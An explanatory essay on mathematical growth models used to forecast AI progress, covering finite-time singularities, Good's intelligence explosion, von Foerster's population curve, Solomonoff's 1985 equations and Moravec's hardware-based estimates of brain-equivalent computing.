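# Models of AI growth as a basis for forecasting, from the mid-1980s to 2026

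## What a growth model of AI is, and where AI stood in 1985

A growth model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a mathematical description of how AI progress changes over time. Forecasters use such models to estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, and how fast progress will go after that. A capable enough machine could design computers and write programs, so progress in AI might speed up further progress. Solomonoff's 1985 model put that idea into equations, and economists, computer scientists and philosophers have since built many related models.

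Every growth model has four parts. The first is a quantity that stands for AI progress, such as the computing power one dollar buys. The second is a growth law, a rule for how fast that quantity changes, usually given its present level. The third is the level that counts as arrival, which the modeller chooses. The fourth is a set of numbers, such as a starting value and a doubling time, which the modeller fits to data.

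Suppose a forecaster believes that a machine able to do one researcher's work needs a thousand times the computing power that a fixed budget buys today, and that the power this budget buys doubles every two years. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, so the machine arrives in about twenty years. If each doubling takes three years instead, the wait is about thirty years. If doubling takes two years but the machine needs a million times today's power, the wait is about forty. If computing power was never the obstacle, the forecaster has tracked the wrong quantity, and getting the other three parts of the model right will not fix the forecast.

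### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast gives a date for an event, for example that a machine with a given ability will exist by 2010, and it can be checked when that date arrives. A conditional projection describes what will follow if some other event happens, for example that if such a machine is ever built, its successors will be ten times as capable within five years. It cannot be tested until its condition is met, which may take decades or never happen. Adding a date for the condition turns the projection into a forecast, which is then subject to errors in both the date and the original projection. Writers use growth models of AI to make both kinds of statement, often in the same paragraph, and people who repeat the projections tend to leave out the condition.

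### Exponential growth, and growth that is faster

Many growth laws for AI take the form

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is its rate of change, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the rate depends on A's current level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sorts the cases by this exponent. With p = 0, the rate is constant and A rises in a straight line. With p = ½, A eventually grows like the square of time. With p = 1, growth is exponential, and with p above 1, it is different in kind.

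If k = 0.1 per year and A starts at 1, the solution for p = 1 is A = e^(0.1t), where t is the number of years elapsed. A doubles about every 6.9 years, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. After a century A is about 22,000, and it remains finite at every later date.

For p = 2 the equation is dA/dt = 0.1A². Dividing by A² and integrating shows that 1/A falls by exactly 0.1 each year. It starts at 1, so 1/A = 1 − 0.1t, and therefore

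A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

A becomes infinite after ten years, when 1/A reaches zero, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

| Years elapsed | A when p = 1 | A when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
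| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. For any p above 1, it falls at 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. With the numbers above, the singularity is ten years away if p = 2, twenty years if p = 1.5 and a hundred years if p = 1.1. If p = 1, it never occurs. A modest error in p can therefore move the date by decades, and p is hard to estimate from early data. In the second year, the two curves in the table differ by about 2%, which is less than the error in most historical series.

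The choice of arrival level, on the other hand, loses much of its importance. On the exponential curve every tenfold rise takes 23 years, so a forecaster who sets the target ten times too low is 23 years out. On the p = 2 curve the rise from 10 to 100 takes eleven months and the rise from 100 to 1,000 about one. (Some growth laws outside this family run faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.)

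Using these models doesn't require believing that the quantity will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on them does. An exponential curve often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches some limit. A faster curve could also describe growth well over a wide range before flattening. Li and colleagues note the same interpretation in recent work on automated AI research, where the date of predicted infinity marks the point at which the model breaks down. This defence is reasonable, but the equation doesn't specify where the breakdown occurs, so the modeller needs other information to estimate how far the quantity will climb first.

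### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that AI progress could feed on itself came well before anyone wrote equations for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

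Three years earlier, Good had listed the practical steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). The first was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The next was to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and then, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. The builders would then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

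Good also answered people who saw no point in the project. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. This guess is important because it implies that machines would pass the human level quickly, but Good offered no evidence for it.

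The argument doesn't include a growth law. It establishes at most that each machine could design a better one, which is compatible with almost any growth curve. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machines improve forever but the total gain never exceeds two units. If the gains grow and come faster each time, the curve may look like the p = 2 column in the table. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explained "explosive" as meaning only that science would advance far faster than it ever had before. He allowed in the essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. In an appended note, an editor worried that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

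Good also forecast when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive, but his argument doesn't depend on those forecasts. In his 1962 essay he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and in his 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He didn't calculate either date. Both papers include neuron counts, but these concern the machine's cost and design, not when it would be built. Both dates passed without such a machine, which is evidence that Good underestimated how hard the first one would be to build, but not evidence against his conditional claim about what would happen afterwards.

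### Von Foerster's population curve

A growth law that reaches infinity at a finite date had already appeared in another field. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve for world population in *Science*. Demographers usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which gives an S-curve. Von Foerster's group supposed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and combine their efforts against nature, so that a larger population lives better and grows faster per head.

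The group fitted this law to 24 historical estimates, as Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The fitted population is 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left until late 2026. Written as dA/dt = kA^p, the law has an exponent just above 2, so the worked example above is very nearly von Foerster's curve with smaller numbers. Its doubling times shorten in the same way, from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, by Shendruk's account.

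The doomsday date, Friday 13 November 2026, was partly a joke. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday.

As evidence for a growth law, though, the fit was better than anything AI forecasters have had, with a typical error of about 7% over two thousand years. The formula also did well on later data. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The gap then grew quickly. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020. The real population had passed 8 billion when the date arrived in November 2026, up from roughly 3 billion when the article came out.

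Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Population growth had improved living conditions, and better conditions had led to more population growth, but this second effect stopped holding. The earlier data could not have revealed the change, because the effect had held for two millennia.

It is not clear that von Foerster's group made a wrong forecast. They wrote in *Science* that population would become infinite "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia", and *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (Time, 1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe it would. The group titled a 1962 reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*. But they also wanted a dramatic date, and the original article said they could "predict doomsday" to within about ten years.

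The curve matters for AI because it may be driven by a cycle that AI could restore. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this cycle, in which a larger population speeds up technological advance and technology in turn supports a larger population. When population growth slowed, the cycle lost its supply of new researchers. With AI, money might buy more researchers directly, since firms can decide to run more copies of a program much faster than families grow. This doesn't mean that every other link in the cycle will hold.

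### AI in 1985

AI had narrow commercial success in the mid-1980s. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to problems in one specialised field. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, describes them as combining a narrow but deep body of knowledge with a reasoning program that draws conclusions from it. Companies sold "shells", ready-made reasoning programs to which a customer's staff added the knowledge. Professors founded firms, and large companies including Texas Instruments, General Motors and IBM had AI programmes. By 1988 there were expert systems for scheduling airline gates, handling pension funds and planning the maintenance of nuclear plants. Each worked only in its own field, and somebody had to extract its rules from human specialists. Most industrial robots could not see and only repeated fixed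 movements.

Governments were spending heavily too. In October 1981, at a Tokyo conference with about 90 invited foreign scientists, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to develop powerful intelligent computers. The United States Department of Defense followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which funded work on autonomous land vehicles, aids for pilots and battle management for aircraft carriers.

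Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Lenat, came closer than others of the time to the loop that Good had imagined. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how it searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. The program picked a topic and a task within it, applied the heuristics that seemed relevant, and reviewed the outcome. Lenat ran it in eight domains, one of which was finding heuristics that help to find heuristics.

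Eurisko designed fleets for the space-combat game Traveller by simulating battles, analysing each outcome, adjusting its ships and fighting again, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*. According to a forum post, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the program won national competitions two years running. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that it also produced some novel designs for three-dimensional microelectronic devices.

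Eurisko was much less impressive as a case of self-improvement. Its predecessor, AM, had found mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code, but when Lenat tried the same method on heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless. Lenat's own research produced the remedy, a new language for writing heuristics. He had also stored the program's control code as data so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but attempts at this "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko could therefore improve its heuristics to some extent, but people still did the work that made those improvements possible.

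None of these systems had an obvious quantity for a forecaster to track. There was no common scale for comparing a program that scheduled airline gates with one that designed fleets, and the field had no accepted measure of general ability. In 1988 Rosenberg still listed working out the dimensions for classifying intelligent systems as a future task. Ord, in 2026, still calls measuring intelligence "extremely thorny" and notes that recent models often track the efficiency of AI software instead. A modeller in 1985 likewise had to track something countable, such as the computing power a dollar bought, the rating of a chess program or the number of facts in a knowledge base.

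## Solomonoff's 1985 model

Ray Solomonoff had worked on machine intelligence for about thirty years when he published his forecast. He took a physics degree at the University of Chicago in 1951 and attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where AI got its name. For most of his life he had no regular employer, and from 1970 he ran a one-man company called Oxbridge Research, as Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). His main result, published in 1960, was algorithmic probability, a general method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. He had a strong interest in general theories of thinking, and his forecast centres on one.

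*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985, *Human Systems Management*) lists seven milestones and the intervals Solomonoff expected between them, which are mostly judgement. It also gives a pair of equations for what would happen once machines could do computer science. These are a conditional projection, which he turned into a forecast by adding a hardware price and a date.

### Milestones A to G

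| Milestone | What it is | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting, the start of modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly a human's problem-solving capacity, in certain fields | A few years after C and D |
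| F | A machine with roughly the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Milestone B, a theory of problem solving, was the bottleneck. By "problem solving" Solomonoff meant everything people would call creative or insightful if a human did it. The theory had to cover learning from data and from the machine's own experience, inventing and testing new concepts, storing information in a useful form, and running all this on real computers. He thought too few people were working on it, and that the commercial success of expert systems was worsening the shortage by drawing bright graduate students into industrial applications. The promising work he mentioned included Lenat's programs, research by Bradshaw, Langley and Simon on how scientists discover laws, Marvin Minsky's picture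 of the mind as many small problem solvers, and his own work on training sequences.

Solomonoff considered a way to bypass Milestone B. As he described it, Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to put a large number of expert systems into one very large, fast computer, and he allowed that this might produce something superficially like Milestone E. He had doubts because expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, while many of the more interesting human activities happen mainly in the unconscious mind. This would not be a problem if the unconscious works like conscious thought, but if it works differently, as he said many people suspected, adding more expert systems would run into serious limits.

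Solomonoff reported only failures on Milestone C. Newell and Simon had not got their General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, to improve its own methods, and Eurisko had not found good heuristics for itself. For Milestone D, he thought a machine would have to learn English roughly as a child does, from simple sentences to harder ones, because the meaning of words shifts with context in too many ways to program by hand. Once a machine could read, it could learn from the world's electronic databases.

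Solomonoff didn't add up his intervals, but they imply calendar dates. If "a few years" means three, the likelier range for B puts Milestone E between 1995 and 2023 and Milestone G between 2016 and 2044. The full range for B puts G between 2015 and 2069. B accounts for 49 of those 54 years of uncertainty, and Solomonoff supports that interval only with the words "I feel". The wide range was honest, but it makes the dates depend mainly on his guess about when somebody would have one very good idea.

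Training the first Milestone E machine would be expensive, but its memory could be copied into others at little cost. After that, each new machine researcher would cost only as much as its hardware. Solomonoff expected that hardware to cost several hundred thousand dollars by 2005 and to halve in price about every four years. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers move computer science forward, so ten thousand copies of the machine would reach Milestone F, a capacity roughly equal to that of the whole field.

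### The two equations

Solomonoff's central idea is that the cost of computing, which normally halves every four years, will halve faster as machines join the research. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, he argued, twice as many researchers are at work and the cost halves every two years. Cheaper computing then buys still more machine researchers. He used five symbols to describe this.

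- t is the time in years from a starting point.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, as a multiple of its size at the start. So c = 1 at t = 0.
- x is price-performance, the computing power one dollar buys, again as a multiple of its starting value.
- R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. With R = 1, one year's budget at starting prices would buy machines equal to the entire human community. With R = 0.1 that would take ten years.
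- A is a constant that links the size of the community to the speed of progress. (It has nothing to do with Milestone A, or with the growing quantity in the general growth law dA/dt = kA^p.)

The number of researchers grows by whatever the year's money will buy:

dc/dt = Rx

Price-performance grows at a proportional rate that depends on how many researchers there are:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The model uses a logarithm because a steady doubling time means a steady proportional growth rate. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when c = 1, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733 per year. If c stayed at 2, doubling would take two years, and if it stayed at 10, less than five months. The human part of the community never changes in size, as Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, so all growth in c comes from machines.

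To get one equation from two, write the price-performance law as dx/dt = Acx and divide the other law by it. Time drops out:

dc/dx = R/(Ac), or c dc = (R/A) dx

Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1)

Multiplying by A turns the right-hand side into Rx − R, and Rx is just dc/dt. Therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

At the start c² − 1 is zero, and the community grows only by R a year. When c is large, the c² term dominates, and the equation becomes the growth law dA/dt = kA^p with p = 2 and k about 0.087. The square comes from a feedback loop in which more researchers make computing improve faster, and better computing makes each dollar add more researchers. If R is zero, c stays at 1, but for any positive R, however small, c becomes infinite at a finite date.

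### Solving it

When R is larger than A/2, about 0.087, the solution is a tangent. With s = √(2R/A − 1),

c = s · tan(Ast/2 + arctan(1/s))

A tangent becomes infinite when its angle reaches a right angle, which happens here after

T = (2/(As)) · arctan(s)

For smaller budgets the tangent gives way to a logarithm. Then s = √(1 − 2R/A) and

T = (1/(As)) · ln((1 + s)/(1 − s))

Solomonoff printed values of T for three budgets. Each is slightly too long.

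| R | T from the exact solution | T as printed in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 years | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | 11.00 years | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | 21.38 years | 21.51 years |

Solomonoff may have solved the equation numerically in small steps. This could explain the error in the printed figures, because the simplest method of that kind underestimates a curve that bends upwards. The error has no practical importance, though later accounts, including Sandberg's, have copied the figures.

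In this table, a hundredfold increase in spending brings the infinite date forward by only 17 years. When the budget is small, cutting it tenfold delays the date by nearly as long as prices take to fall tenfold, which is 13.3 years if they halve every four years. The delay is rather less when the budget is large. A forecaster who uses this model can therefore be very wrong about investment and still get the decade roughly right, as long as the equations hold.

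The path to infinity is less smooth than a single date suggests. This is the case R = 0.1:

| Years from t = 0 | Researchers (c) | Price-performance (x) | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | about 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | zero |

Machine researchers become as numerous as human ones after five years, nearly half the total time. By then c has doubled, which is fast but not strange, and less than six years remain before the equations stop giving finite values. The later rise in c from 10 to 100 takes about one year, during which the computing power a dollar buys has to rise a hundredfold.

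### Ten million dollars for a brain

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in forty years. In 2025, one machine would therefore cost about $10,000, and ten thousand would cost about $100 million.

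He set t = 0 at that point and assumed a budget of ten million dollars a year, a tenth of the price of a full community. This makes R = 0.1 and T about 11 years, which puts the "infinity point" in about 2036. Solomonoff gave no reason for choosing ten million, which would have bought one brain's worth of hardware a year at 1985 prices, but the choice matters little because R has a weak effect on the date. A budget of 100 million a year would move the date to about 2030, and one million a year would move it to about 2046.

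Solomonoff was imprecise about what t = 0 marks. He wrote that spending the 100 million would "put us at t = 0", which suggests Milestone F, when ten thousand running machines together match the capacity of the human field. People and machines together would then make c = 2, and the cost of computing should already be halving every two years. But his equations start at c = 1 with a four-year halving time, which means no machine researcher has arrived yet. Sandberg takes the starting point to be Milestone E, the first machine with near-human ability, reasoning that computers add little to the community before then.

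These three readings give dates between 2032 and 2036. Starting in 2025 with c = 1 gives 2036. Starting in 2025 with ten thousand machines already at work, so that c = 2, shortens T to 8.4 years and gives 2033. If the start is Milestone E in 2005, ten thousand machines cost about 3.1 billion dollars at that year's hardware prices. A budget of ten million dollars a year then gives R = 0.0032, a T of 27 years and a date of 2032.

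A bigger problem is that the dollar example doesn't account for when the milestones would be reached. The year 2025 comes entirely from the price of hardware, which gives no reason to expect intelligent machines by then. By Solomonoff's own estimates, Milestone B could come as late as 2035 and Milestone E more than a decade after that. The date of 2036 therefore depends on the development of a theory that he thought would most likely take 2 to 25 years but might take 50.

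A delay in the theory would postpone the infinity point by a shorter time. Suppose that Milestone E arrives in 2045. After twenty more years of falling hardware prices, ten thousand machines cost about three million dollars, so the same ten million a year buys three communities' worth in the first year. The equations then reach infinity after 2.7 years, in late 2047. The twenty-year delay in the theory postpones the infinity point by about twelve years. It also shortens the transition from eleven years to less than three, which leaves people much less time to react. Solomonoff didn't work out this case, but it follows directly from his equations, and I think it is one of their more useful results.

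### The afterthoughts

After correcting the paper, Solomonoff added a page of second thoughts, including that his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be 3 to 10 times too low. If the price halves every four years, a threefold error delays the infinity point by 6.3 years and a tenfold error by 13.3, which moves it from 2036 to between 2042 and 2049.

The other has the opposite effect. He now thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor "and probably much more". He argued that two scientists working independently do about twice as much as one, and two who communicate well do far more. But people communicate mostly in words, which are a very narrow channel, and have poor access to concepts their colleagues never put into words. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail.

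If both errors are tenfold, they cancel and the date stays at 2036. If the hardware costs ten times as much but the machine can be a hundredth of the size, the date is about 2023. The revised estimates span more than 25 years, which is a fair measure of the uncertainty in the original date.

The argument about communication is also weaker than the one about price. It starts from human scientists, who already know how to do research, and no measurements support it. It doesn't fit the equations either, because they make progress proportional to c, and Solomonoff left them unchanged. With R = 0.1, T is 11 years under these equations, but it would be 6.9 years if progress rose with the square of c and 17.9 years if it rose with the square root.

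### What Solomonoff thought the infinity meant

Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that when such infinities appear in science, they usually indicate that the equations stop being valid near the infinity point. He identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the model's weak assumption. That fall had depended on radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integration. He saw several new ones coming, enough for the cost to fall by "several more orders of magnitude". For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

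Solomonoff thought an infinite growth factor was "a bit high", but he considered a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years very likely, and this would count as Milestone G. The cost of computing would have to fall by a factor of about a thousand between 1985 and 2025, and then by a further factor of about 8,700 to reach c = 100 with R = 0.1. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude in all. "Several" orders of magnitude might include seven, but the last two would have to come within about a year. Reaching Milestone G therefore requires the equations to hold far into the range where Solomonoff had doubts about them.

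Sandberg would judge such a model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. That test is hard to apply to Solomonoff's model because its loop had not started in 1985. He could fit only the four-year halving time to data, and that describes a world without machine researchers.

The paper's subtitle is "Reflections on social effects", and Solomonoff used the growth factor of 100 to give readers a sense of scale. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. This comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers produce discoveries a hundred times as fast, in physics and engineering as well as in computing. He noted that people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

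Solomonoff hoped that the machines would explain each new technology and predict, within limits, the results of social action. If no explanation of a technology was possible, he thought people would be foolish to use it. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, and people can bias a prediction by choosing what data to supply or how to phrase the question. He added that even good predictions might not lead to wise decisions.

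### The story of the halving intervals

Many readers know Solomonoff's idea in a simpler form. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, calls it "Solomonoff's law" and states it in the words of a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years, and once AI systems do the research, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. So their speed doubles two years after they reach human equivalence, again one year later, again six months after that, and so on. Ord gives much the same account and adds up the intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so the singularity arrives after four years.

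The story of researchers who think faster with every improvement in hardware is a good explanation of why the date is finite, and it goes back to Solomonoff's remark that the halving time itself halves. It differs from his 1985 model because the existing researchers speed up without anyone paying for the upgrade. In the model, a machine keeps the capacity it had when it was bought, and better technology only makes the next purchase larger. The equations therefore include a budget, R, which the story lacks, and they give anything from 4.5 to 21 years, while the story gives a single number.

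The story also begins once machines have taken over the research, so it leaves out the slow start in Solomonoff's equations, where people do all the work at first and machines join them gradually.

The two versions accelerate at different rates as well. In the story, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. In the equations with R = 0.1, the first four doublings of price-performance take 3.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1 years, so each takes about 70% as long as the one before. The reason is that x ends up proportional to c². The number of researchers follows the law with p = 2, but price-performance follows the same kind of law with p = 1.5. Anyone who asks for "the" exponent of Solomonoff's model has to say which quantity they mean. (Hans Moravec later wrote equations in which faster computers drive progress directly, and these are closer to the story.)

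### Three premises

Sandberg values growth models because they "force us to show our assumptions". Solomonoff's equations are short enough that one can read the assumptions off them:

1. Brain-equivalent hardware gets steadily cheaper and, once a general theory exists, works as a researcher.
2. Progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, human or machine.
3. The loop has no minimum duration and no scarce input.

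The first premise lets Solomonoff add Rx, a quantity of computing power, to c, a number of researchers. It combines a price trend, for which he had decades of data, with a claim about software that he had no data to support. The price trend could continue exactly as he expected and the hardware still be unable to do research, because nobody had found the theory.

The second premise is the equation d(ln x)/dt = Ac. Solomonoff set the constant A from a single fact, that costs halve every four years with the research community of the time. This doesn't establish what a larger community would do, because it is equally consistent with a law in which doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress and one in which doubling them makes no difference. The equation also assumes that progress never gets harder. A community of a given size improves price-performance by the same percentage each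 year, whether computing is at its 1985 level or a million times better. In economists' notation for research, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at once, and β measures how fast further progress gets harder. Solomonoff's law has λ = 1 and β = 0. With β at zero, any positive λ leads to infinity at a finite date, so the infinity depends as much on this unstated assumption as on the feedback he described.

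The third premise, implicit in the equations, is that money turns into working researchers at once and their discoveries immediately lower the price of the next machine. The model leaves out the need to build factories, wait for experiments and find more electricity. These omissions may do little harm at the start, when the price of computing takes four years to halve. By the time c reaches 100, the industry has two weeks to design, manufacture and install hardware with twice the computing power per dollar.

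## Other quantitative forecasts of the period: computing power, chess and knowledge

Most people who made quantitative forecasts of AI's growth between the mid-1970s and 1990 did not use Solomonoff's feedback loop. They chose something measurable, usually computing power, worked out how fast it was growing, and estimated when it would reach a level they associated with human ability.

### A million PDP-10s

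Hans Moravec spent much of the 1970s at Stanford trying to make a vehicle steer itself with a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture, so a single test could last hours, and many of his ideas for improving it would have made it 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that computers needed to be far more powerful. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he revised in 1978, tried to estimate how much more.

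His standard of comparison was vision. Physiologists understood the layers of nerve cells near the retina fairly well, and programmers had written code for some of the same operations, such as finding edges. The calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so treat what the eye sends to the brain as an image of a million points.
2. The eye handles about ten images a second.
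3. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. If it computes as intensively as the retina, it applies about a thousand operations to each image, or 10,000 a second.
4. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image.

Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a gap of 1.6 million. Moravec then took off a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the visual system to 100,000 PDP-10s. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, put the visual cortex at about a tenth of the brain, which makes the whole brain worth a million. (This second essay has a slip in it. Ten thousand operations a second is 36 million an hour, and he printed 3 million. The printed gap of 100,000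 is right only if he meant to take off the factor of ten again.)

Moravec got a similar answer with a more abstract method. He defined computing power as log₂ N / t, where N is the number of states a device could move to next and t is the time the move takes. A brain of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, scores 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 scores about 8.5 million, which makes the ratio 4.7 million. Moravec called this "about a million".

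Both figures depend on how people program the machine, which makes their agreement less impressive. Moravec's million assumes tightly written machine code. By his account, engineers who took PDP-10s apart and rewired the components for vision might need "perhaps only one". Programmers who used interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language common in AI, would need 10 to 100 times his estimate.

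Moravec based his growth rule on the price of an electronic switch, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. In 1978 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so the million of them needed for human equivalence cost $1 billion. For $1 million to buy human equivalence, the price had to fall by a factor of a thousand, which would take fifteen years at the usual rate, until 1993. Moravec expected it to take ten years, until about 1988. He thought the price would fall a hundredfold in the first five years, as manufacturers put processors into stoves, washing machines and cars, and then tenfold in the next five.

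Moravec's trend is much steeper than Solomonoff's. A tenfold fall every five years means that prices halve every eighteen months, whereas Solomonoff, writing in 1985, assumed that they halve every four years. The two men nearly agreed about the starting price, since Moravec's billion dollars would have fallen to about $40 million by 1985, which is within Solomonoff's revised range for the cost of a brain. But a fall from $40 million to $10,000 takes 18 years on Moravec's trend and 48 on Solomonoff's.

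### How the hardware date moved

Moravec's view was unpopular. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Solomonoff had a similar reason for treating a theory of problem solving as the bottleneck. Moravec answered with an analogy to flight: given enough power a shingle will fly, and people learn to refine an aeroplane once they have a poor one in the air. He argued that faster computers would likewise let researchers try crude methods, compare the results and find better ones, so the rate of progress in software would depend on the rate of progress in hardware.

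His forecasts changed a good deal over the next twenty years. The rows for 1988 come from his book *Mind Children*.

| Year of forecast | Operations a second to match a brain | Cost of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | About 1 trillion | $1 million | About 1988 |
| 1978 | About 1 trillion | $10 million | About 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | Before 2010 |
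| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Tens of millions of dollars | About 2008 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |

The two 1978 forecasts differ because they start from different hardware. For the later date, Moravec priced ten thousand of the largest scientific computers at $100 billion and assumed the price would fall 10,000-fold in twenty years. The earlier date was based on microcomputers, which gave far more computing for the money, though nobody had yet made a million of them work together.

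Much of the apparent delay in Moravec's forecast, from the top of the table to the bottom, comes from changes in the third column. In 1974 he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By 1998 he was waiting for a machine cheaper than a human worker, since nobody would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitating one person. For a machine costing roughly ten million dollars, the date moved only from 1998 to about 2008, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power had grown a hundredfold.

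Moravec based one of his best-known dates, 2010, on an analogy with evolution rather than on the price curve. In 1978 he noted that about 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from people. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so the next thirty-year step should bring "truly smart machines" in 2010. The analogy has a growth rule of a sort, one stage every thirty years, but he chose the stages himself and had only three of them.

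Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, simplified the retina calculation. Vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so it does the work of a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. In *Mind Children* he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got a tenth of that. He thought volume was the better guide because neurons in the brain are mostly larger than those in the retina.

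Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded as plausible, so the check would have supported almost any estimate.

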